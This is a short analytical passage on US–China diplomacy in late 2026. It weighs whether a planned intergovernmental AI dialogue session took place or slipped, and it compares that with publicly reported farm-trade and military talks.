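The presidents' meeting was separate from the AI dialogue planned for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave November 27 as the date of the next session. By December 4, neither government seemed to have published an account of the session. The two sides may have held it privately or postponed it.

The public record of other talks is clearer. Officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on November 23 and 24, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that military officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss unsafe encounters. It also reports that the presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

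If the AI session did slip, the chip rule is the most likely cause. The rule came out 11 days before the reported date, and both Chinese ministries that deal with the dialogue had objected to it. Farm trade is also easier to agree on than AI. No Chinese official appears to have blamed an American company for any delay. Such a statement would be the best evidence yet that rhetoric had harmed the talks.
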